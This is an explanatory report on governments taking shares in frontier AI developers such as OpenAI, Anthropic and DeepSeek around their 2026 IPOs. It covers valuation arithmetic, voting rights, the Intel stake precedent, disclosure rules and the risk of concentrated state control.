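# State ownership of frontier AI developers before they go public, and the risk of concentrated national control

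## Frontier AI developers, stock market listings and the forms of state ownership

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Few companies fit this description. In the United States they include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, and xAI (owned by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). During 2026 governments began to buy, demand or be offered shares in such companies, often shortly before a developer's planned initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public on a stock exchange.

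State participation means any government holding in a company, whether the state bought it, received it as a gift or took it by law. Governments have long owned parts of oil companies, railways and banks. Frontier AI raises the further worry of power concentration, in which a small group gains control over a society and other institutions can no longer check it. Owning shares in a leading developer might make it easier for such a group inside a government to get access to advanced AI. It might also let the state restrain the founders and investors who would otherwise control the technology alone. The effect depends largely on ordinary company law and finance.

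### Why developers need outside money

Developers need specialised chips in large data centres to train frontier models and then to answer customers' requests, and they must reserve the chips long before the revenue arrives. "Securing world-class compute [computing power] requires commitments made years in advance," OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in a post quoted by the capital-markets magazine IFR. In January, Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's reported data-centre commitments at $1.4 trillion by 2033. By that January, the company had raised about $64 billion in total.

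Sales cover only part of the cost. *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and could use up $45 billion in cash that year and another $40 billion in 2027. Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, against roughly $13.5 billion at OpenAI, though the OpenAI figure comes from press reporting and the Anthropic figure from a regulatory filing. Anthropic still sought more than $100 billion from investors in November, largely to pay for more computing capacity.

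Developers may also raise outside money to keep their staff, not only to buy chips. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) pointed out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs a hedge fund that could finance the developer for years. DeepSeek nevertheless held its first outside funding round in June and raised $7.4 billion, almost $3 billion of it from Liang himself. According to some reports, it did so because rivals were luring its researchers with stock options, and options on shares that no investor has priced are a weak counter-offer.

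### From private rounds to a listing

A private company raises money in funding rounds. In each round it negotiates a sale of new shares with a limited group of investors, such as venture capital firms, large technology companies or state funds.

Alder, an invented company, has 9 million shares. Its founders hold 6 million, and early investors and staff hold the other 3 million. A new investor agrees that Alder is worth $900 million, or $100 a share, and pays Alder $100 million for 1 million new shares. The $900 million is the pre-money valuation. Adding the new $100 million gives the post-money valuation, $1 billion. The new investor owns 10 per cent of the company. The founders still have 6 million shares, but their stake has fallen from 66.7 per cent to 60 per cent. This fall in the existing owners' percentage is called dilution. If the new shares are sold at a fair price, dilution does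 not reduce the value of existing shares, so the founders' shares are worth $600 million both before and after the round.

Alder's private valuation of $1 billion is an estimate of the whole company's value based on the share price in the round. One investor bought a tenth of the company at that price, and the valuation applies the same price to the nine tenths that did not change hands.

Press reports of a company's valuation often omit whether the figure includes the money just raised. OpenAI closed a round of $122 billion in March 2026. CBS News, in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, gave the company's value as $852 billion, while Quartz (2026) gave $730 billion for the latest round. Both are right, because the first figure includes the $122 billion and the second does not. The March investors get about 14 per cent of OpenAI once they have paid in full. Anthropic's last private round,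 in May, raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), or $900 billion before the new money. The new investors got a little under 7 per cent.

In an IPO, a company offers its shares to the whole market. To list in the United States, it files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, and may keep the draft confidential during the review. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had submitted such a draft. It said it had not settled on a date because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. Before the sale, a company must publish a prospectus with its accounts and the risks it faces. Investment banks, acting as underwriters, collect orders from investors and agree a final price with the company.

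Anthropic went through these last steps in November. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but sold 980 million at $83. The regulator cleared the offering on 18 November, and trading on Nasdaq began the next day. The underwriters then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought total proceeds to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this for new shares, and the rest went to existing holders who sold some of theirs.

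Most insiders must wait to sell their shares after a company goes public. This waiting period, called a lock-up, commonly lasts about six months for staff and early backers after an American IPO. It is meant to keep heavy selling from pushing down the price. Investors in a private round can also accept a lock-up, sometimes for years.

Before a company lists, a state fund negotiates with it directly and can ask for special terms, including access to unpublished financial information. After the listing, the state can buy shares on the exchange without the company's agreement, but it gets the same shares and published accounts as every other buyer.

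### Valuations and listing status in December 2026

A listed company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, which can be counted in more than one way. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at its IPO price of $83 a share. The shares ended their first day at $97, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a lower total. The $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted figure, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), so it includes shares the company has not issued but may have to, for instance to staff with stock options. It implies about 18 billion shares, while the $1.3 trillion implies a little over 13 billion.

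The first-day gain was gone by 24 November, when Anthropic's shares fell as low as $75.61, valuing the company at $999.5 billion, before closing at $81.91 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*). The same share count gives a market value of about $1.08 trillion at the close.

OpenAI has put off its own listing. In June the New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027. According to a summary of that report by the AI news site The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was insisting on a valuation of $1 trillion, while advisers pointed to volatile markets and the poor performance of SpaceX's newly listed shares. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but demand fell short. On 1 December the Financial Times, citing six people familiar with the negotiations, reported that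 OpenAI was now seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had moved the IPO to the first half of 2027.

About $11 billion of that money had come in by early November, according to Radar Digital. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that hesitant investors complained of opaque finances and of how fast OpenAI spends. The round was still open on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The $1.25 trillion valuation is therefore a target, and the last completed round, in March, valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

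DeepSeek has had less trouble. Its June round valued it at more than $50 billion, and by July it was reportedly seeking new money at a valuation of up to $71 billion. In October it completed a $15 billion round, nearly double its initial target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Zhipu and MiniMax have traded on the Hong Kong exchange since January, so public investors now set their valuations.

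Each figure in the table is dated because several are months old. The SpaceX figure is the company's value at its IPO, not its market value in December, and it covers the rocket business as well as xAI.

| Developer | Valuation | Date of figure | Listing status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $852 billion (completed round); $1.25 trillion (target) | March 2026; 1 December 2026 | Private; IPO expected in the first half of 2027 | Radar Digital |
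| Anthropic | About $1.08 trillion (market value, calculated from share price) | 24 November 2026 | On Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Faisal |
| SpaceX, including xAI | $1.77 trillion (at IPO) | June 2026 | Public in the United States since June 2026 | Oreskovic |
| DeepSeek | Above $50 billion (completed round); up to $71 billion (sought) | June 2026; July 2026 | Private; Shanghai listing possible in early 2027 | Gordon; TechNode |
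| Moonshot | Just over $30 billion (round near completion) | July 2026 | Private in July, with a Hong Kong listing in preparation | Gordon |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Market price, changes daily | n/a | In Hong Kong since January 2026 | Gordon |
| MiniMax | Market price, changes daily | n/a | In Hong Kong since January 2026 | Gordon |

### Economic rights and control rights

A shareholder's economic rights are the claim to dividends and to the value of the shares. Control rights are powers over decisions: votes, board seats, vetoes and access to inside information. In the simplest company, a shareholder who owns 10 per cent of the value casts 10 per cent of the votes. Many technology companies issue classes of shares with unequal votes, so an investor's portion of the votes can differ from their portion of the value.

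Suppose that each of the founders' shares in Alder carries ten votes and every other share carries one. The founders then hold 60 per cent of the company's value but cast 60 million of the 64 million votes, or 94 per cent. The new investor has 10 per cent of the value and 1.6 per cent of the votes. If any shares the founders sold became ordinary one-vote shares, as such shares commonly do, the founders could sell five sixths of their holding and still have a majority. They would own a tenth of Alder's value and cast 10 million of the 19 million votes.

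An investor's control depends on more than its votes. The investor with 1.6 per cent of the votes could have made its $100 million conditional on a board seat, monthly accounts and a veto over any sale of the company, none of which would appear in its ownership percentage.

Some investors in recent deals received votes and others did not. Alongside its IPO, Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. They paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for another class of shares, which suggests that a vote was worth little to them. In DeepSeek's June round, commercial investors reportedly agreed to have no votes and a five-year lock-up, while a Chinese state fund received votes and had no lock-up.

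### The forms of state participation

The most familiar form is a purchase. A government could invest in Alder's round on the same terms as any other investor. The company would receive $100 million, the state would get 10 per cent of the value, and its say would depend on the class of share and the contract. A government can also buy existing shares. The seller then receives the money instead of the company, and only the seller's percentage falls.

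A state can also receive shares as a gift. Founders can give some of their own shares, which reduces only their stake, or the company can issue new shares to the state, which dilutes all existing owners. Donors may hope for goodwill, contracts or lighter regulation in return. Because these depend partly on the government, a company may find it hard to refuse when officials suggest a gift.

A company cannot refuse a tax in shares. Suppose a law requires Alder, which now has 10 million shares, to give the state a tenth of the company in new shares. Alder has to issue about 1.11 million of them. It receives no money, so it is still worth $1 billion, but each share is now worth $90 instead of $100, and the founders have lost $60 million. This route is practical for the state because it requires neither cash nor an agreed valuation, as the state receives a tenth of the shares whatever their price.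 The legislature decides whether those shares carry votes.

A golden share is a small or symbolic holding that carries a special veto or appointment right. British governments kept such shares in several companies that they privatised in the 1980s, mainly to block unwanted takeovers. A golden share in Alder might be worth $100 and still let a minister forbid the company's sale to a foreign buyer. It would give the government control but almost no economic interest, the reverse of a large block of non-voting shares.

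A state can hold any of these stakes through a fund instead of a ministry. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, and many invest abroad for financial return. Other state funds have an industrial purpose, such as China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, the state investor in DeepSeek. Legally, the fund usually votes the shares. How far ministers can direct that vote depends on the fund's rules and on who appoints its managers.

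State participation often goes together with the status of national champion, a company that a government favours because it serves national economic or strategic aims. But a government can favour a company through contracts, cheap loans or protection from foreign rivals without owning shares in it, and a sovereign fund can hold shares in a foreign developer that is not a national champion in its own country. Gordon observed that Chinese companies seen as national champions either dominate their field or work to replace technology that American export controls keep out, and that they tend to list first on the mainland. DeepSeek's choice of Shanghai fits this pattern. Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong, where MiniMax and Zhipu already trade, but a mainland company needs approval from China's securities regulator to list there too.

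A government that "owns 10 per cent" of an AI developer may therefore have only a claim on profits, or it may also have a board seat, a veto and the right to see unreleased models. The percentage alone doesn't show which rights the state has or what it can do with them.

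## How a high private valuation shapes a deal with the state

A developer that negotiates with a government over shares often wants something other than money. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Capital still matters to Anthropic, since the same filing showed roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. It matters more to OpenAI, which cut its fundraising plan after a heavy sell-off in publicly traded AI shares, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). Private investors can supply capital, but only a government can offer lenient rules, protection from foreign rivals or permission to sell a product abroad, and few private customers can match the size of its contracts.

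Government permission to release a model can be very valuable to a developer. In June the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. Fortune (2026), citing media reports, said that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had got the model to give out information about software vulnerabilities and had reported this to the White House. The department lifted the controls at the start of July. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue.

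Governments may want a stake for financial return, influence or security. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* described President Trump's interest as mainly financial and calculated that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders also wants influence. His bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies, and he argued that votes and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens", as American Action Forum quoted him. On security, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has defended the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel as important to the defence industry.

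The state's financial and security aims can conflict once it owns shares. If it holds 5 per cent of a developer, its stake gains $5 billion for every $100 billion added to the company's value, and loses $5 billion if a safety rule lowers that value by $100 billion. A government that cares mostly about returns therefore has a reason to help the company grow, as Axios pointed out. A government that invested for security may have to accept a lower share price to impose its conditions.

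### Why the state seldom pays the full price

In August 2025 the US government received 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion. The same sum would buy about 1 per cent of OpenAI at its March valuation of $852 billion, and 0.7 per cent at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A government that wants a noticeable percentage of a leading American developer therefore needs tens of billions of dollars or some other form of payment. The United States runs a budget deficit, so it would have to borrow to buy such stakes, and economists on the left and right have raised this problem (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). This helps explain why the American proposals rely on gifts of shares and taxes paid in shares. China's state fund could invest cash in DeepSeek, which was worth about a seventeenth as much as OpenAI.

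Intel was already listed and does not develop frontier models, but its deal is unusually well documented because a shareholder sued. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, summarised the court papers, which Wired had obtained. Early in August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump on 11 August. Later that month a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary for Intel's directors, Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested that the government's goodwill could help Intel, for example with customers.

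The minutes of Intel's board described the proposed economic terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, such as the immediate release of the money. The money consisted of grants that Intel had won earlier but not yet received, so the government obtained shares with funds it already owed, or at least had promised, to the company.

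### The arithmetic of a stake

If a company with N shares issues n new ones to the state, the state owns a fraction f = n / (N + n) of the company. Solving for n gives n = N × f / (1 − f). For a 5 per cent stake, the company must issue new shares equal to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 per cent, of its existing shares. A 50 per cent stake requires as many new shares as already exist. Every existing owner's percentage is multiplied by 1 − f.

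The table applies this to OpenAI and an investor who owns 10 per cent of it, assuming that the state pays nothing and that the gift does not change the company's value.

| | State receives 5% | State receives 50% |
|---|---|---|
| New shares, as a percentage of existing shares | 5.3% | 100% |
| The 10% holder's new percentage | 9.5% | 5% |
| Value of the state's stake at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
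| Value of the state's stake at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $625 billion |
| The 10% holder's loss at $852 billion | $4.3 billion | $42.6 billion |
| The 10% holder's loss at $1.25 trillion | $6.3 billion | $62.5 billion |
| Rise in company value that would cancel the loss | 5.3% | 100% |

If the state instead paid the full price for new shares, the 10 per cent holder's stake would shrink to 9.5 per cent but still be worth $85.2 billion. The state would pay OpenAI $44.8 billion for 5 per cent, slightly more than $42.6 billion because the payment would raise the company's value to $896.8 billion.

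As the last row of the table shows, a gift of 5 per cent of the shares pays off for the existing owners if the government's favour raises the company's value by more than 5.3 per cent, which is $45 billion at the March valuation and $66 billion at $1.25 trillion. A contract that adds $20 billion to the company's value falls short in both cases. As the valuation rises, it becomes harder for any single contract to justify giving away a fixed percentage. Freedom to release new models, or avoiding a tax on half the company, affects the whole business, so its value rises with the valuation. On this arithmetic, a very highly valued developer has reason to trade shares for favourable rules and much less reason to trade them for contracts.

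Intel's deal lies between a purchase and a gift. The company issued 433.3 million shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). These made up 9.9 per cent of all shares after the deal, or about 11 per cent of the number before it. The government paid $20.47 a share on a day when the stock closed at $24.80, so it received shares worth $10.7 billion for $8.9 billion of grants. Intel's shareholders gave up the discount of about $1.9 billion if the company would never have received the grants otherwise, or the full $10.7 billion if the grants were certain to arrive anyway. Intel also got relief from most of its obligations under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law behind most of the grants, according to The Standard's *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales future grants*.

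It also matters whether the parties state a deal in dollars or as a percentage, because a private valuation changes between funding rounds. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) describes OpenAI's retreat from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion in its autumn round. That took $7.5 billion off the notional value of a 5 per cent stake. A company that expects its value to rise should prefer to promise a sum in dollars, because $42.6 billion was 5 per cent of OpenAI in March but would be only 3.4 per cent at $1.25 trillion. A government with the same expectation should ask early for a percentage.

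### Before and after the IPO

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and in Delaware the board of directors decides whether to issue shares. If the government wants a class of shares with special voting rights, or if the company's charter does not allow for enough new shares, the shareholders must usually vote to change the charter. Large investors in a private company commonly have further rights by contract, such as a veto over new classes of shares and a right to buy part of any new issue. A few venture funds may therefore be able to block a gift of shares to the government or demand something in return for their consent. These contractual rights usually end at the IPO.

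A listed company must follow exchange rules instead. Nasdaq requires a shareholder vote if a company privately issues new shares equal to 20 per cent or more of its existing ones at below the market price. By the formula above, 20 per cent in new shares gives the recipient 16.7 per cent of the company. A board could therefore transfer 5 per cent to the state, or Intel's 9.9 per cent, without a shareholder vote, but would need one to transfer half the company voluntarily. A tax paid in shares would need only the legislature's consent, though owners could challenge it in court as a seizure of property.

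Listing also determines the kinds of share on offer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, through a single share with no claim on profits. A government that buys on the exchange gets ordinary Class A shares and can acquire only part of the other 49.9 per cent. Non-voting Class N shares bought from one of Anthropic's business partners would generally convert into voting shares on the sale.

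A company can keep a deal with the state secret far more easily before it lists its shares. A private company need only tell the investors who have a right to know, and the public may learn of a negotiation from the press, if at all. Deutscher (2026) writes in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that OpenAI first approached the White House about a stake more than a year before Bloomberg reported it in June. A listed company must report a material agreement within four business days. Intel (2025) disclosed in its filing that the government's warrants gave it the right to buy more shares at $20 each. The filing also showed that the Commerce Department could not transfer its securities for a year and could then sell them only through broad offerings managed by banks. The public knows less about some other deals, and the Council on Foreign Relations complained that the administration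 had given few, if any, details of how it structures its stakes.

Different people can sue before and after an IPO. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on behalf of the company, usually because its own directors will not. Delaware generally allows this only if the shareholder already owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision. People who buy in an IPO therefore cannot bring such a suit over a stake that the board gave away months earlier. They can sue if the registration statement left out or misstated something material about the stake.

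Intel already had many public shareholders when it made its deal, and one of them, Richard Paisner, challenged the deal in court. According to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' legal liability, he demanded internal documents in November 2025, as Delaware law allows, and Intel refused, saying he had no credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. The blog reported that he sued the directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department in March 2026. He alleged that the board had given up $11 billion of stock under threat for no meaningful consideration, and that Intel's law firm had a conflict because it had earlier promised the administration $100 million of free legal work. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported that the department moved the case to federal court in April. A judge is due to hear the motions to dismiss the case on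 10 December.

OpenAI and Anthropic shareholders face a legal hurdle that Intel's do not. Both developers are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. This gives a board an additional defence if it makes a gift to the public. To sue over that balance, shareholders must own, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the company, which was $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Once a company lists on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, which widens the group of possible plaintiffs from a few very large investors to thousands of funds and wealthy individuals.

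A developer that wants to give shares away with little scrutiny has good legal reasons to do so before its IPO, provided its main investors agree. Public investors can then consider how the gift affects the value of the shares when they decide whether to buy, but only if the prospectus describes it fully.

### What a prospectus must say about a state holder

An American prospectus must name every holder known to own more than 5 per cent of any class of voting shares. It could therefore omit a government that owns exactly 5 per cent of such a class, or one that owns a much larger non-voting stake. Other rules would still require the company to disclose most of the arrangement. It must describe the rights attached to each class of shares and the material risks to its business, attach its important contracts, and list the shares it sold privately in the previous three years. It can ask to black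 out commercially sensitive terms in those contracts.

Intel's warnings to its shareholders show what the section on risks might contain. The company earned 76 per cent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it cautioned that a large government holding could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel warns shareholders that the US government's 10% stake could hurt*. Intel also warned that other agencies might become unwilling to support future grants. Asianet Newsable reported that a change in the law or in the courts' view could call the validity of the whole transaction into question.

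Some drawbacks of having a state shareholder appear only later. In March 2026, in a case about the Chinese display maker Tianma, the head of the US patent office ruled that a company partly owned by a government can lose the right to challenge patents before the office's tribunal. Lawyers in patent disputes may now use the same reasoning against Intel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intel’s Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy* (2026).

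A developer must disclose political trouble even when no government owns its shares. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's prospectus listed its dispute with the Pentagon among the risks to the business.

### Implicit guarantee or political risk

Investors may see a state holding as an implicit guarantee. They would believe that the government would probably rescue the company, though it has not promised to, and would steer business towards it in the meantime. Lenders would then accept lower interest and buyers would pay more for the shares. Investors may instead see political risk, because officials could interfere with the company's decisions and the next government could cancel the deal or punish the company for it.

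Share prices at first sight seem to support the guarantee. Shares in listed companies in which the US government took stakes had risen by an average of 85 per cent since the stakes were announced or first leaked, whichever came earlier, according to an Axios count summarised in Briefly's *Trump government stakes give Midas touch to companies*. Aniket Shah of the investment bank Jefferies attributed the gains to the belief "that you now have a customer and a spokesperson in the government".

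Intel's case shows how hard such a number is to interpret. Delphi Digital found that the shares rose 5.5 per cent on the day of the announcement, after rising more than 20 per cent as news of the talks leaked. By the end of 2025 they were at $36.90, which was 80.3 per cent above the government's purchase price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *President Trump’s Stock Bets Have Crushed the Market* (2026), but 49 per cent above the market price on the day of the deal, because the government had bought at a discount. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained only 7.7 per cent between the deal and early January, so the general market explains little of the rise. Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Intel, announced in September, explains more. Nvidia's chief executive denied that the administration had any part in the investment. If he was right, much of Intel's gain had little to do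 with state ownership, but otherwise it reflects the value of the government's favour.

The later record is less favourable. *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (Rami and Griffin, 2026) followed three of the companies to August 2026. Intel was up more than 300 per cent in the year since the first report of the talks, but down 37 per cent from its June peak. The rare-earths producer MP Materials gained over 150 per cent in five weeks, then lost nearly 27 per cent over the following year. Trilogy Metals, a Canadian exploration company, rose from $2.09 to $10.60 within days but had fallen back to $3.62. Its agreement included approval for a road in Alaska that it needed to reach its mining claims, and the initial rise may have reflected that approval.

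The 85 per cent average cannot show that state ownership in itself raises value by anything like that amount. It measures raw price changes over many months, in companies that officials had picked because demand for their products was strategically important and often growing. A proper event study would compare each company with similar ones over the few days around the first leak, and subtract the change they have in common. The sharp early jumps do suggest that traders expect favours, but the reversals suggest that they overestimate those favours or buy because others are buying.

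Finance economists are more pessimistic about the long run. The Kent Clark Center's *Government as Owner*, published a few weeks after the Intel deal, reports a poll in which 67 per cent agreed that US government stakes measurably harm corporate performance and more than 80 per cent agreed that they substantially harm corporate governance, with answers weighted by the respondents' confidence. These figures reflect expert opinion rather than measured effects. Share prices could still rise, since government protection can make a company more valuable even as it becomes worse run. Campbell Harvey of Duke University feared that other companies would send business to the state's favourite for political reasons, which would misallocate resources, but he thought the Intel stake was the least bad option given the dependence on chips from Taiwan and South Korea.

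Political risk has begun to affect investors' decisions. Mark Malek, whose firm Siebert Financial owns Intel shares, told Rami and Griffin that the firm had not bought more because Paisner's suit might undo the government's stake. If the court finds that the CHIPS Act does not allow the government to demand shares for grants, its holdings in IBM and GlobalFoundries could also come into doubt. The risk is greater for a company that hopes to go public soon, because a lawsuit over who owns part of it could delay the offering or lower the price.

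Anthropic's IPO is a small test of the opposite situation, in which a developer is in open conflict with the government. The company went public within months of the export controls and disclosed the Pentagon dispute in its prospectus, yet it still sold its shares above the planned price range. Buyers might have paid more without the conflict, but fast revenue growth evidently outweighed it, and Anthropic reached a valuation of about $1.5 trillion without needing a state shareholder.

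### Insurance, or a share of the gains

Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government to own a stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A state that owns part of a company loses money when it restricts that company or lets it fail.

Sanders's bill, one of the threats, would cost existing owners half their holdings. An owner who weighs gains and losses equally would give up 5 per cent as a premium to remove a one-in-ten chance of that loss. An owner who thought the chance was higher would expect to gain from the gift, as long as it removed the threat.

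A 5 per cent state holding would probably do little to protect a developer against losses. Governments rescue companies whose failure would do wide damage, and a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments to suppliers may already be one of them. The US Treasury took about 60 per cent of General Motors while rescuing it in 2009, and had owned no such stake beforehand. A holding of that 5 per cent size could influence regulation more, because officials make many small decisions about export licences, testing and procurement, and few of these attract as much attention as a rescue.

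How well the insurance works also depends on who governs. Axios reported that David Sacks, who remained a White House adviser after his time as its AI "czar" ended, cautioned against taking stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them once in power. Shares that win goodwill from one administration can give the next one voting rights, access to company information or a political target.

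OpenAI gives a different reason for its offer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that a financial stake for the public is the best way to share the benefits of AI, and wants other leading developers to contribute as well. The dates lend this some support. OpenAI had outlined a public wealth fund in April and had spoken privately to officials before that, while Sanders announced his bill on 2 June, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the offer cannot have begun as a response to the bill. It may still have been a response to the general hostility towards AI companies that produced the bill. A company can sincerely want to share its gains and also notice that doing so makes regulators friendlier.

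The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects that a 5 per cent fund either rests on hype or is far too small to cover the damage AI will do. The sums are modest at present. Split among roughly 340 million Americans, 5 per cent of OpenAI was worth about $125 a person at the March valuation and would be worth about $184 at $1.25 trillion. Trump has promised that such arrangements will make the public "very rich". A 5 per cent stake could do that only if the developers' value grew many times over, and a government that had promised voters this growth would find it harder to slow the companies down.

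## China's state fund in DeepSeek

In June 2026 a Chinese state fund bought voting shares in DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose cheap V3 and R1 models had surprised the industry in early 2025. The fund paid about 1 billion yuan ($148 million) for 0.28 per cent of the company, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control of almost all the rest. Even a holding this small could matter if it came with special rights, but DeepSeek has published none of the contracts.

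### Two funding rounds and a pause

High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, funded DeepSeek until 2026. In April that year DeepSeek began its first search for investors, mainly to pay for computing power and model research, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* gives the initial figures as $300 million or more at a valuation of $10 billion, or about 3 per cent of the company. The round closed in mid-June at more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), nearly 25 times the initial sum, and the valuation had risen fivefold.

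*How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that about 20 billion yuan of the June money came from Liang. His purchase is weak evidence of DeepSeek's value, because a founder who owns nearly all of a company mostly pays himself when he buys its new shares. The roughly 31 billion yuan from other investors is better evidence.

DeepSeek never announced the round, and the reported valuations differ. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek set to raise $7 BN in funding* (2026), citing Reuters, gave a range of 350 to 400 billion yuan including the new money, and one of Jiang's sources put it at about 400 billion. Stock-exchange filings point to the lower end. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026; the figure is in Singapore dollars), the luggage maker Anhui Korrun disclosed that a fund it had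 backed paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan. Jiuan Medical's filing implies about 357 billion. Neither company said whether the money bought new shares, existing ones or shares with different rights.

Within a month DeepSeek was planning another round. Reuters reported a target of up to 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion. On 25 July, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company had paused the round, telling some prospective investors by word of mouth not to expect to sign in the coming days. They attributed the pause partly to Liang's annoyance at viral posts that claimed to reproduce his remarks to June's investors, including comments on China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. Bloomberg, which published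 the article, had not verified the posts.

Talks resumed after the pause, though no report gives the date. By late October DeepSeek had raised about 105.5 billion yuan, which TechNode and others reported as $15 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the company's valuation, including the new money, at about 615.5 billion yuan, or $91.7 billion. People quoted by The Information said DeepSeek doubled its target midway because Nvidia's best chips were becoming more expensive and because it worried about an AI bubble, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

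### The chip fund and the AI fund

In May the press expected the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, to lead DeepSeek's first funding round. The Big Fund has financed China's domestic chip industry since 2014. Jiang reported that Liang was the largest backer instead. The state investor that took part was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the AI fund).

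The state's AI fund is legally separate from its chip fund, known as the Big Fund. But when the state set up the AI fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, nearly all of that capital came from the Big Fund's third phase. A small amount of chip-fund money therefore reached DeepSeek indirectly.

The change of fund matters mostly because the Big Fund would have led the round. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms for everyone and often gets a board seat. The AI fund supplied about 2 per cent of the June money, which would not normally give an investor much say over the terms, even its own. Yet it got better terms than Tencent, which invested ten times as much. Nobody has publicly explained why the Big Fund did not lead. Liang may have refused it, or officials may have decided that a company with such eager private backers didn't need the state's money.

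The AI fund spent less than 2% of its capital on the June purchase, so it could have paid for a much larger stake.

### How the June structure works

Commercial investors put their money into a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, which bought the DeepSeek shares, so they are not shareholders of DeepSeek themselves. Limited partners supply the money and receive most of the gains, while a managing partner, in this case Liang, runs the partnership and casts its votes. The investors also did not expect board seats, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026). Their five-year lock-up ends early if DeepSeek goes public.

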